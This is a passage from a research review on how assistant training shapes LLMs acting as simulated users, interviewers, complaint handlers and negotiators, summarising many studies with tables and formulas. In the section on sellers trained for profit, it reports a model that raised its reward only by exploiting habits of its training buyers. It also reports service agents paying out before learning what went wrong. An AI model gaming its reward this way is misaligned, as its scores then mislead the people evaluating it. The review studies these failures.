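| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 0.2% | 80% | 90% |
| Leaving at the right time (F1 score out of 100) | 1 | 4 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 63% | 94% | – |
| Sticking to the user's original request | 71% | 78% | 95% | – |

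The assistants did badly even though their prompts told them to keep messages short, spread information over several turns and make the occasional typo. In the test of staying in role, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and its conversation partner replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually dropped the role and tried to answer the question.

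Naous and colleagues trace these habits to the polished, cooperative manner that assistant training rewards. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) supports the point about style, since post-trained models given the opening of a text continued it less like human writing than their base models did. Cooperation is a problem when a model plays the user, who leads the conversation and sometimes has to be stubborn. In the last test in the table, the other side couldn't answer the user's question and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o didn't stick to the original question in 29% of cases, much like a counsellor who lets a client change the subject.

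Overly cooperative simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. GPT-4o solved 75% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57% when UserLM-8b did. Some of the drop may be due to UserLM-8b's own faults, since it is a small model and often added demands that weren't in the task. Still, the same concern applies to the simulated patients and students in the ChatThero and mathematics-tutor experiments, because a simulated patient who is too easily persuaded would make almost any counsellor look effective.

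### A direction for the user's role

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the user's role in the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B. They chose 720 real conversations of 24 types and had the model reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting the assistant's pattern of activity from the user's removes much of what relates to the topic. The average difference is a direction, v, which they call the user role vector. They then used activation steering, as Cho and colleagues had, to push the model along this direction as it wrote:

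$$
\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}
$$

- h is the model's original activity at one layer, written as a list of numbers, and h̃ is the activity after the push.
- The double bars give the length of a vector, so the push is always a fixed fraction of the original activity.
- α is that fraction. The researchers went up to 0.3, because stronger pushes degraded the model's behaviour.

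The push clearly changed the model's style. When the goal was to get help assembling flat-pack furniture, a push towards the user's role made the model write a greeting and a brief request. With a push away from that role, it asked for a check of every part against the diagram, instructions about pre-drilled holes and advice on tightening the fasteners. An LLM judge scored how brief, informal and sparing with information the messages were, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.5 without a push, 3.8 with a push towards the user's role and 1.1 with a push away from it.

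The effect on behaviour was less realistic. The model read 735 real conversations and predicted at each turn whether the user would give up. The strongest push raised the share of conversations in which it predicted an early exit from 48% to 67%, but it picked the right turn no more than 6% of the time at any setting. In another test, the model played a student in a mathematics lesson. The table shows the share of the student's messages that contained each behaviour.

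| Behaviour | Real students | No push | Strongest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Showing a misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| Making a mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Asking a clarifying question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

The push made misunderstandings about as common as they are among real students, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes. With it, the simulated student also asked twice as many clarifying questions as a real one.

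A prompt that described the individual student's habits, knowledge and message length, and asked the model to reason first, worked better than the push. It raised the model's similarity to that student from 2.6 to 3.5 out of 5, while the strongest push raised it only to 2.7. Adding the push to a prompt that described the student's writing style reduced similarity from 3.5 to 3.2, because it obscured the individual's traits. Personas failed in Binz and colleagues' tests, but these descriptions covered how a particular student wrote and worked, which is far more specific than age or nationality.

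The vector points weakly away from most of the assistant-like traits Jeong and colleagues examined, such as being cooperative and accommodating. This fits the idea that the assistant's character interferes with playing a user. They studied only finished assistants, so they can't show that assistant training caused this interference.

### Matching a partner's wording

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and phrasing, which linguists call convergence. It is a shallow form of adaptivity, but researchers have measured it in both base models and the assistants made from them. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had eight Llama and Gemma base models and their eight instruction-tuned versions take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, starting at the sixth turn. They could then compare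 each reply with what the original speaker had said at that point.

Base models often matched the other speaker's vocabulary and message length more closely than the original speakers had. The assistants generally matched less, which often brought them closer to the human level. However, the assistants repeated names more than people did, while the base models repeated them at close to the human rate.

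*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) measured how much grammar the same models reused from the last message when replying to the everyday dialogues. The method breaks sentences into rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and counts how many rules from the last message reappear in the reply. Assistants reused 19% to 26% of them, compared with 14% to 17% for base models.

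This greater overlap isn't by itself evidence of more adaptation, because the assistants' replies contained more grammatical structure and so also overlapped more with unrelated messages. Among replies with the same amount of structure, assistants had about 40% lower odds of reusing a given rule than base models did. By this measure, every base model copied more than people did, and three of the eight assistants were indistinguishable from people.

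Assistant training therefore seems to reduce this kind of matching, but mostly where it was excessive. Blevins and colleagues suspect that base models match so closely because they learned to continue documents in a consistent style. If so, their matching has little to do with responding to what a partner needs.

In real use, assistants can still match their partner's wording far more than people do. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured how much more likely each side of ChatGPT conversations in eight languages was to use a word just after the other had used it. In English, the increase for common nouns was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users, compared with 10 to 13 for people talking to other people. Some of this difference comes from the assistant's job, since an answer to a question about mortgages can hardly avoid the word "mortgage". The study did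 not compare ChatGPT with base models.

### Expressive and reserved users

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested a less mechanical form of adaptivity. GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash handled hotel and restaurant bookings for simulated users, each with one of ten personality traits. In some conversations the assistant had no guidance about personality. In others, its prompt told it either to adapt to whatever the user revealed or exactly which trait the user had. Two LLM judges then rated from 1 to 5 how well its tone, pace and recommendations suited the user. These are some of the results from the 9,000 conversations:

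| Simulated user | No guidance | Told to adapt | Told the user's trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 2.02 | 3.46 | 4.74 |
| Neurotic | 2.65 | 3.82 | 4.17 |
| Disagreeable | 1.29 | 1.81 | 3.17 |
| Introverted | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.53 |
| Emotionally stable | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Closed to new experiences | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.31 |

The scores averaged 2.22, 2.70 and 3.40 across all ten traits, so these assistants could adapt more than they did by default. Nearly all the improvement came with users who showed their personality openly.

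The simulated users partly explain this result. Introverted and closed users wrote only about seven words a turn, and the judges could barely detect their traits, so the assistant had little to respond to. But even with the user's introversion stated in the prompt, the score rose by only 0.35. The rating may also miss subtler kinds of adaptation. In 62% of direct comparisons, the judges thought introverted users would be more satisfied with the assistant that tried to adapt, against 30% for the one with no guidance.

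Higher adaptation scores didn't always mean better service. When told that a user was disagreeable, Qwen3 and Gemini mirrored the user's hostility. Across all three models, judges preferred the assistant without guidance for these users in 68% of comparisons. Guidance about personality also lowered average truthfulness scores slightly, from 4.71 out of 5 to 4.61 when the prompt told the assistants to adapt and to 4.54 when it gave the user's trait. The study compared finished assistants under different prompts, so it doesn't show whether assistant training made them less attentive to reserved users.

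### Does a loss in one ability carry over to the others?

Naous and colleagues also tested how well different models predict real users' messages, given a general description of what the user wanted. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The training conversations came from WildChat, and PRISM is a separate collection.

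| Llama 3 model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1B base model | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| 1B assistant | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| 8B base model | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| 8B assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| 8B base model after training to write user messages (UserLM-8b) | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The assistants predicted users' messages better than their base models did, although Binz and colleagues found the opposite for choices in experiments with the same model family. Base models may predict messages less well partly because chat is less familiar to them. But they were the better starting point for training a model to write user messages. After Naous and colleagues did this training, the model that started from the 8B assistant had a perplexity of 27.3 on PRISM, while the version that started from the base model scored 14.9 or lower. Whether assistant training seems to help or hurt therefore depends on whether researchers test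 a model as it is or train it further first.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people differ, while models trained on behavioural data often do worse at predicting individuals. A model could therefore get better at predicting the range of people's choices and worse at predicting an individual's, or the reverse.

The case for a link between prediction and adaptivity is strongest in long interactions. It helps a negotiator to foresee that an insulting offer will provoke retaliation, and the assistants in Shapira and colleagues' repeated games were relatively poor at predicting how people react. They might therefore negotiate worse, but the researchers didn't test them as players. A conversation partner can also make up for poor foresight by responding well afterwards. For example, a tutor who can't guess which step a student will get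 wrong can still notice the mistake and explain that step again. None of these experiments compared how well a base model and its assistant respond in this way.

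## How well do assistants lead an interview or a service call?

In most chats the user sets the task and the assistant responds. An interviewer has to lead by deciding what to ask, probing thin answers and moving on when a topic is exhausted, without hinting at a preferred answer. Staff who handle complaints need similar skills, because they must find out what happened before they can offer a fair remedy. A single transcript of either kind of conversation can therefore provide evidence about professionalism, coverage and adaptivity. It can also show where polish causes problems, since a compliment that is harmless in an ordinary chat can bias an interview.

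Most studies of these tasks compare finished systems with each other or with people, so they can reveal a weakness but can't show that assistant training caused it.

### Compliments and missed follow-ups

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of AI and human interviewers. University students answered questions about politics and democracy from either GPT-4 Turbo or a fellow student using the same questionnaire. Research assistants checked every interviewer turn against a set of guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview.

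The different kinds of interviewer had similar total numbers of violations, but they tended to violate different guidelines. The table shows each kind's share of the violations of each guideline.

| Guideline | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Listen actively, by restating the answer to check it | 6% | 94% |
| Follow up on surprising or unclear answers | 88% | 12% |
| Don't judge whether an answer is right | 67% | 33% |
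| Don't suggest possible answers | 25% | 75% |

GPT-4 Turbo seemed attentive because it restated people's answers, but it often didn't follow up on them. When it judged an answer, it was usually to encourage the person, as when it called someone's definition of politics "quite insightful". Such praise is typical assistant politeness, but it shows respondents which answers are welcome.

The experiment included only five AI interviews and six human ones, so the percentages are rough. The missed follow-ups may also have had little to do with the model's training. GPT-4 Turbo had followed up appropriately in earlier tests by Wuttke and colleagues, who suspect that small changes to the prompt caused the failure.

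A later study supports that suspicion. Ivey and colleagues tested five AI interviewers, including InterviewGPT from the 2024 experiment, this time running on GPT-5.4 mini. Its main fault was almost the opposite, in that it tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer. One participant complained that this was the sixth time. Repetitive questioning was the most common failure in the interviews that participants rated worst. InterviewGPT was persistent in these cases but didn't adapt when the person had nothing to add.

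### Does a warm interviewer ask worse questions?

No study seems to have scored professionalism, coverage and adaptivity together across a range of models. The closest is *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026), which compared models available in autumn 2025. The researchers recorded ten people answering 54 fixed questions, in Russian, about subjects such as family, work and health. Each model read the same answers and decided after each one whether to ask a follow-up. GPT-4o played the respondent and answered the follow-ups.

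Three experts in the psychology of language then judged the follow-ups without knowing which model had written them. They decided whether each one had a kind tone, was needed, drew on earlier answers and let the respondent answer in their own way.

| Model | Follow-ups per interview | Characters per follow-up | How the experts' ratings compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 45.7 | 293 | Drew heavily on earlier answers, but least often needed |
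| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.2 | 266 | Close to the middle on most criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.8 | 248 | Kindest tone and least leading |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.8 | 240 | Drew heavily on earlier answers, slightly more leading |
| GPT-5 Chat | 19.4 | 185 | Most often needed |

Gemini was the warmest interviewer and the least leading, so a warm tone doesn't have to make questions less neutral. But the differences in neutrality were modest, because every model avoided leading questions at least 80% of the time.

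The clearer trade-off was between thoroughness and restraint. Grok asked more than twice as many follow-up questions as GPT-5 Chat, often when the respondent had already given a complete answer. It could also overuse earlier answers, and in one interview it brought up the respondent's high neuroticism score 24 times.

Panfilova and colleagues told every model to be empathic and to avoid leading questions, so the ratings may not reflect the models' default behaviour. The task was also easier than a real interview, because a recorded person can't get tired or take offence.

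Ivey and colleagues also counted supportive statements and leading questions, but they don't report whether the interviewers that offered the most support did worse on other measures. Such a pattern would be weak evidence about training, because all five interviewers ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts and software.

### Do the scores hold up with real people?

Ivey and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether simulated interviews can predict how an AI interviewer will perform with people. They ran 15 studies with 450 participants, using each of the five interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. They then repeated the studies in InterviewPlayground, their simulated environment.

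Each simulated participant has 200 invented memories, only six of them written to be informative about the topic. It also has a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, including talkativeness, self-reflection and willingness to disclose private matters. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five memories that seem most relevant, with some random error to imitate forgetting. A language model then uses them to write an answer that fits the traits. A vague question may therefore fail to retrieve the informative memories, and a reserved participant may hold back even when the question is good.

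The simulated and human results correlated at 0.86 on average across 12 measures, six of which are in the table. The last two columns show how well three human experts agreed with each other, and how well the LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with their median rating. Both columns use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as the kappa scores in the counselling study.

| Measure | Correlation between simulated and human studies | Agreement among experts | Judge's agreement with experts |
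|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the interview guide | 0.95 | – | – |
| Adaptiveness | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Leading questions | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Support and rapport | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Overall experience | 0.67 | – | – |
| Comfort | 0.60 | – | – |

The judge agreed with the experts on adaptiveness, leading questions and rapport about as well as the experts agreed with each other. For coverage, the team compared the topics that the judge and the experts thought an answer addressed. The average overlap between their lists was 0.69, where 1 means identical lists.

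These correlations are impressive, but each is based on 15 data points from only five interviewers. A single interviewer who asks far more leading questions than the rest can produce a high correlation. Scores can also correlate without matching, and the simulation underestimated both comfort and overall experience.

Comfort was the hardest measure to predict, partly because real people often hid their discomfort. People reluctant to share private matters tended to report an uncomfortable question or leave a note in the survey afterwards rather than tell the interviewer. Simulated participants said they didn't want to discuss a subject, and the interviewer then moved on. A simulation can therefore make an interviewer look more sensitive than it would be with a reserved person, who gives it far fewer cues to adapt to. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' booking assistants had similar trouble with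 introverted users.

### Covering the guide

An interviewer can easily raise its coverage by asking more questions, but long interviews wear people out, and a rigid list leaves no room for the unexpected. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, turned this balance into a formula for the usefulness of an interview:

$$
U = \alpha\,C - \beta\,L + \gamma\,E
$$

- C is coverage. Each planned subtopic gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the answers deal with it, and C is the total.
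- E is the same total for emergent subtopics, which are relevant matters that the participant brings up and the guide doesn't list.
- L is the cost to the participant. In the team's tests, the first ten questions were free and each later one cost 1.
- α, β and γ are weights that the researcher chooses.

The test guide had 48 subtopics, and the team set α to 1/48, β to 1/72 and γ to 1/24. After the free questions, a question that fully covers a planned subtopic raises U by about 0.007 (1/48 − 1/72). A question that fully covers an emergent subtopic raises U by about 0.028 (1/24 − 1/72), four times as much. A question that yields nothing new lowers U by about 0.014 (1/72).

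Their interviewer, SparkMe, regularly simulates how the conversation might continue and favours the directions that should raise U most. The team compared it with four other designs in interviews with 200 simulated workers about AI in their jobs. All five designs ran on the same Qwen3 model.

| Interviewer design | Final coverage, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| SparkMe | 0.977 |
| InterviewGPT | 0.930 |
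| MimiTalk | 0.903 |
| LLMRoleplay | 0.894 |
| StorySage | 0.643 |

Changing only the design, with the same model, raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.98. A low score may therefore reflect the software around a model more than the model's own habits. The judge that gave these scores agreed only moderately with human experts (a Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.52).

SparkMe also had an advantage because its team scored it on much the same goals it was built to pursue. In Ivey and colleagues' studies, which included all five designs, LLMRoleplay had the best coverage with both real and simulated participants. It simply asks specific questions about every subtopic, probes when an answer lacks detail and makes clear transitions. The two teams used different models and defined coverage differently, and Ivey and colleagues also limited interviews to 30 minutes, so each ranking could be right for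 its own setting.

In another test, Anugraha and colleagues assigned 70 workers in seven professions to SparkMe or MimiTalk, and the workers rated SparkMe's interviews as better and more adaptive.

These comparisons don't include human interviewers, who are the natural standard for professionalism. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of asking homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI moderator running on GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 people, professional moderators interviewed 24, and another 154 people recorded answers to fixed questions with no follow-ups. The table shows the average number of themes people covered.

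| Part of the interview | AI moderator | Human moderator | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the product and feelings about it (3 themes) | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Purchase journey (up to 9 themes) | 7.29 | 6.08 | 5.90 |
| Awareness of the brand (up to 4 themes) | 3.32 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Opinion of the brand (up to 6 themes) | 5.88 | 5.12 | 5.52 |

The AI moderator covered more themes than either alternative in three of the four parts. In the other part, almost everyone covered all three themes. This is a large improvement over the 2024 experiment in drawing people out, although the model, prompt and subject were all different.

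However, the scoring may have favoured the AI. GPT-4o counted themes from the written objectives that both the human and AI moderators received. An AI that works methodically through the list will score well, while a professional may deliberately spend longer on something more revealing. People talked for an average of 11.3 minutes with human moderators and 8.1 minutes with the AI. They also went into more depth with a human in the first part of the interview, where the AI was limited to three turns. In the other three parts, the AI's interviews were at least as deep.

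Deng and colleagues also counted the distinct customer needs that the interviews revealed, such as wanting lower energy bills. In samples of 24 interviews, the AI found about 112 and the human moderators 109, compared with 76 for fixed questions. The AI covered more themes than the moderators but found hardly any more needs per interview. Its main advantage was cost, since about $5,000 bought enough AI interviews to find 238 needs.

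People sounded noticeably more positive and energetic when speaking to a human. With the AI, they sounded much the same as people answering fixed questions, so adaptive questioning alone didn't make the conversation livelier. The AI also couldn't respond to how people sounded, because it received only a transcript of their words. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of AI voice interviewers that convert speech to text.

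### What adaptive follow-ups add

If adaptive questions help an interviewer understand someone, the transcript should make that person's later choices easier to predict. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving a language model each participant's interview transcript and asking it to predict that person's reactions to advertisements and marketing claims. The predictions were about equally accurate whether the interview used adaptive or fixed questions. On ratings of the advertisements, for example, accuracy was 0.743 out of 1 with adaptive questions and 0.742 with fixed ones.

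The two kinds of interview involved different people. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) compared adaptive and fixed follow-ups on the same people. An AI interviewer asked ten main questions about a person's life and outlook, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Participants also faced 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, including everyday versions of the trolley problem. In one group, 26 people also answered four fixed follow-ups.

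GPT-5 then predicted each person's choices. For those 26 people, it was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.8 to +4.2 percentage points, so the study rules out a large advantage for adaptive questions but not a small one.

This was a hard test for any kind of follow-up, because even the full interview barely improved the predictions. Across all 46 participants, GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer scored 40.7%. Another model examined the wrong predictions and found that 85% of the time, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom showed what they would choose in a particular dilemma.

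The adaptive follow-ups did help GPT-5 identify personality. Given two guesses, it identified a person's Myers-Briggs type 33% of the time from the main answers alone and 54% of the time with the follow-ups added. But Su and colleagues compared adaptive follow-ups with no follow-ups, so fixed ones might have worked as well.

Adaptive questioning can therefore broaden an interview without making the person easier to predict. This limit on prediction matters if the purpose is to build a simulated copy of someone, but much less if it is to learn what customers need.

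### Paying before asking

Customer service adds a different professional demand because the agent can give away the company's money. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a test built from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. A simulated customer first tells only part of the story and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. GPT-5 then scores the agent from 1 to 5 on three kinds of fairness: how it treated the customer, how well it ran the process, and whether the outcome suited the harm. The researchers also recorded goodwill, the discretionary compensation the agent finally offered.

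These are simple averages across the five industries:

| Model | Overall fairness | Goodwill offered | Customers who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 41 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 3.58 | 48 | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 58 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.75 | 38 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 13 | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 39 | 57% |

Giving away more money didn't reliably make an agent fairer. Qwen3-32B offered the most but scored well below DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which offered about 30% less. Llama offered very little, and that didn't help either. Every model scored higher on the outcome than on how it treated the customer or handled the process. GPT-5, for example, averaged 3.94 for outcome, 3.31 for treatment and 3.50 for process.

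The agents often offered compensation before they knew what had gone wrong. Qwen3-32B did so in its first reply in 92% of cases, by which point it had heard roughly 19% of the customer's story. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. Such an offer may please the customer, but it spends the company's money on a problem the agent doesn't yet understand.

When Ng and colleagues gave the agents the whole story at the start, all three kinds of fairness improved and the agents responded with more empathy. They also offered moderately more money, so early offers weren't necessarily too large. Without the full story, an agent could stay polite while learning little and making limited progress, and politeness can easily hide this failure to get the whole story. These results suggest that the agents were better at responding to a problem than at finding out about it.

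The agents also adapted poorly to different customers. They tended to wait for passive customers to offer information instead of asking for it, and they could give in too easily to aggressive ones, much like the counselling models that stopped pushing when a client resisted.

Simple written procedures raised overall fairness by 0.40 to 0.47 points in each of the four models tested, so these models could handle complaints better than they did by default. Adding example cases to the procedures removed much of the gain, perhaps because the models had difficulty reconciling the cases with the procedures.

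The benchmark uses simulated customers and has no human agents for comparison. GPT-5 was the main judge as well as one of the models tested, although the team checked the rankings with judges from three other model families. Goodwill payments are an ambiguous sign of professionalism because a generous one is sometimes the right response to a serious failure, and most of the models did offer more for more severe complaints.

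Ng and colleagues also tested one model before and after further training, which is rare in work on interviews and service calls. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate good conversations, then used DPO on pairs of replies chosen to correct the faults they had found.

| Qwen3-8B | Treatment | Process | Outcome | Goodwill offered | Customers who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 2.85 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 86 | 21% |
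| After imitation training | 3.39 | 3.34 | 3.68 | 51 | 9% |
| After imitation training and DPO | 3.69 | 3.46 | 3.60 | 45 | 4% |

The trained model treated customers better while giving away about half as much money. Most of the saving came from imitation training. DPO then mainly improved how the model treated customers, while the outcome score fell from 3.68 to 3.60, which could be chance. Because Qwen3-8B had already been trained as an assistant, the experiment can't show where its tendency to overpay came from, but it shows that further training can greatly reduce it.

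## Is the cost smaller in larger models?

Most of the training experiments described so far used models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are probably far smaller than the leading commercial assistants. If larger models can become polished without losing other traits, those experiments overstate the problem for them. Researchers have had some reason to expect this since the first large assistants, but the early evidence was about test scores rather than conversation.

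### What the early studies measured

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest alignment interventions helped larger models more and did not harm their performance. The next year, the same group at Anthropic used RLHF to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared these assistants with their base models on seven tests of knowledge and language, such as school science questions and trivia.

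The small models had what the team called "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained only the question, and as well as their base models when it also contained worked examples. Worked examples show what kind of answer is wanted, so training may have helped the large models mainly to recognize this without examples. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier findings that larger models learn more effectively from further training and forget less of what they had already learned.

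None of the seven tests measures a conversational trait, so a model could improve on all of them and still drop its position as soon as a user objects.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Larger reward models were better at judging both at once, and their accuracy depended less on the mix of training data. If assistants lose persistence because the reward doesn't distinguish a gentle push from a harsh one, a larger reward model might help. The team didn't test that, but they did warn that alignment research on small models alone could mislead anyone who extrapolates from it.

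### Assigned characters that fade

Larger models are better at keeping up a role over a long conversation, which is a form of persistence. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues told seven assistants to play fictional characters, such as the boastful hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan, in others. They cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions there to see how the model's behaviour had changed.

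The models gradually stopped keeping to their characters, and this happened faster when the user wanted help. Fidelity to the character had dropped significantly by about the seventh round of those dialogues, but only near the end of the interviews. The models drifted back towards their default behaviour. Words typical of the character became rarer, and phrases typical of the same model without a character became more common. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe this default as a helpful Assistant identity that developers cultivate during post-training. With this kind of drift, a tutor that should only ask questions might gradually start giving answers.

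To test the effect of size, Luz de Araujo and colleagues fitted this model:

$$
\text{gap} = a + b\,s + u + \varepsilon
$$

- The gap is a model's score at the end of the dialogue minus its score at the start, so it is negative when the character fades.
- s is the size step: the smaller model in each family, the larger one, or Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- b is the change in the gap with each step up in size, and a is a constant.
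- u allows for differences between combinations of character and model family, and ε is the remaining error.

Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones. For fidelity within the dialogue, b was 13.76 (95% confidence interval 5.37 to 22.15), apparently on a 100-point scale. For questions about the character's life and expertise, it was 17.90 (12.86 to 22.95).

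The size steps are uneven. One model family goes from 4 to 27 billion parameters and another from 8 to 49 billion, while the top step is a single closed model, Google's Gemini. The estimate therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of anything else that sets Gemini apart.

The models also followed ordinary instructions less well in character than out of it. That gap shrank by 8.90 points with each step up in model size, as one would expect if larger models can do better on both sides of the trade-off. But this figure depends on the study's least reliable measure. The LLM judge and a human rater barely agreed when judging replies to ordinary instructions (a kappa of 0.12), partly because both replies were often acceptable.

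The study included no base models, so it can't show that assistant training causes the drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a long conversation dilutes the description of the character. Larger models may simply handle long texts better. The dialogues in the study were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

### Sellers trained for profit

A study from October 2026 measures how the effect of training itself changes with size. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used reinforcement learning to train four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 assistant as sellers. Each seller bargained with another language model over a contract with 7 to 10 terms, and neither side knew how much the other valued each term. The reward was:

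$$
r = S - 0.05\,q - 0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\,n-9)}{3}
$$

- S is the value of the deal to the seller, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. If there is no deal, S is −0.3.
- q is the share of the seller's turns that the software couldn't read.
- n is the number of rounds, up to a limit of 12.

A deal worth 0.6 that is reached in the twelfth round, with every turn readable, therefore earns a reward of 0.55. A program calculates the reward from the final contract, so there is no judge who might favour a pleasant manner. The reward does not depend on how the buyer fares.

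Tabacof and Joglekar then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in its training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The gains below are changes in average S. The learning rate is the size of each training step.

| Model size | Score before training | Gain at the standard learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
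| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard rate, larger models gained more. At the higher rate, the 4.5-billion model gained the most, although training at that rate was only about half as long. The apparent effect of size therefore depends heavily on the rate, which researchers often choose once and apply to every model.

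The smallest model gained less than the largest partly because training changed it less. The training logs show that, at the standard rate, the largest model ended up more than five times as far from its starting point as the smallest, measured by KL divergence. Tripling the rate moved the smallest model roughly as far as the largest had moved at the standard rate, and its gain rose to about half of the largest model's. In studies of side effects, too, a small model that keeps its persistence through training may just have changed less.

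Even the trend at the standard rate may not be due to size. The two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and about half of the rise in gains occurs where the architecture changes. The larger models also used more computing power, and the team trained each size only once at each rate.

### A higher score with worse behaviour

Two of the training runs raised the score but failed some checks on the seller's behaviour. In one, Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its score rose by 0.050, but the whole gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the buyers used in training. The model did no better against Claude than before.

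More than half of this seller's turns began with "I appreciate", up from 16% before training. It leaked fragments of code into 92% of its messages and sent buyers unfilled templates such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]". It was courteous and extremely persistent, but it didn't adapt. When it failed to reach a deal, it had repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns.

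The other run used the largest model at three times the standard rate. The model passed all four checks the team had planned, but 30% of its turns began with the same three words, compared with 14% after training at the standard rate. In negotiations over a used car, it opened as if it were the buyer 78% of the time, up from 14%. The team added these two checks after seeing results, and the buyer test also flagged most of the smaller models. Still, a large model can evidently develop odd habits while its score improves.

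Larger seller models weren't always better for the buyer either. At the standard rate, the buyer's losses equalled 88% of the seller's gain with the 12-billion model and 93% with the 31-billion model, while buyers had no detectable losses with the 4.5-billion model. At the higher rate, the shares for the two larger models fell to 55% and 48%, and the combined benefit to buyer and seller rose.

### Why an earlier study found the opposite

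Tabacof and Joglekar contrast their result with that of Hou and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models benefited less from RLHF with a fixed reward model. They attribute the difference to flaws in learned reward models, which a stronger assistant finds and exploits sooner. The seller's reward comes from a formula, so it lacks those flaws. With such a reward, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its better existing strategies more often, and a larger model probably has more of them.

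This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. A formula also isn't a complete safeguard, since in the failed run the smallest model exploited the habits of its training buyers instead.

If the explanation is right, model size has no fixed effect on how much training for polish weakens other traits. A larger model would learn more of whatever the reward measures, which would help if the reward covers persistence and directness, but could hurt if it mostly measures whether a judge likes the reply.

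### Training away from polish

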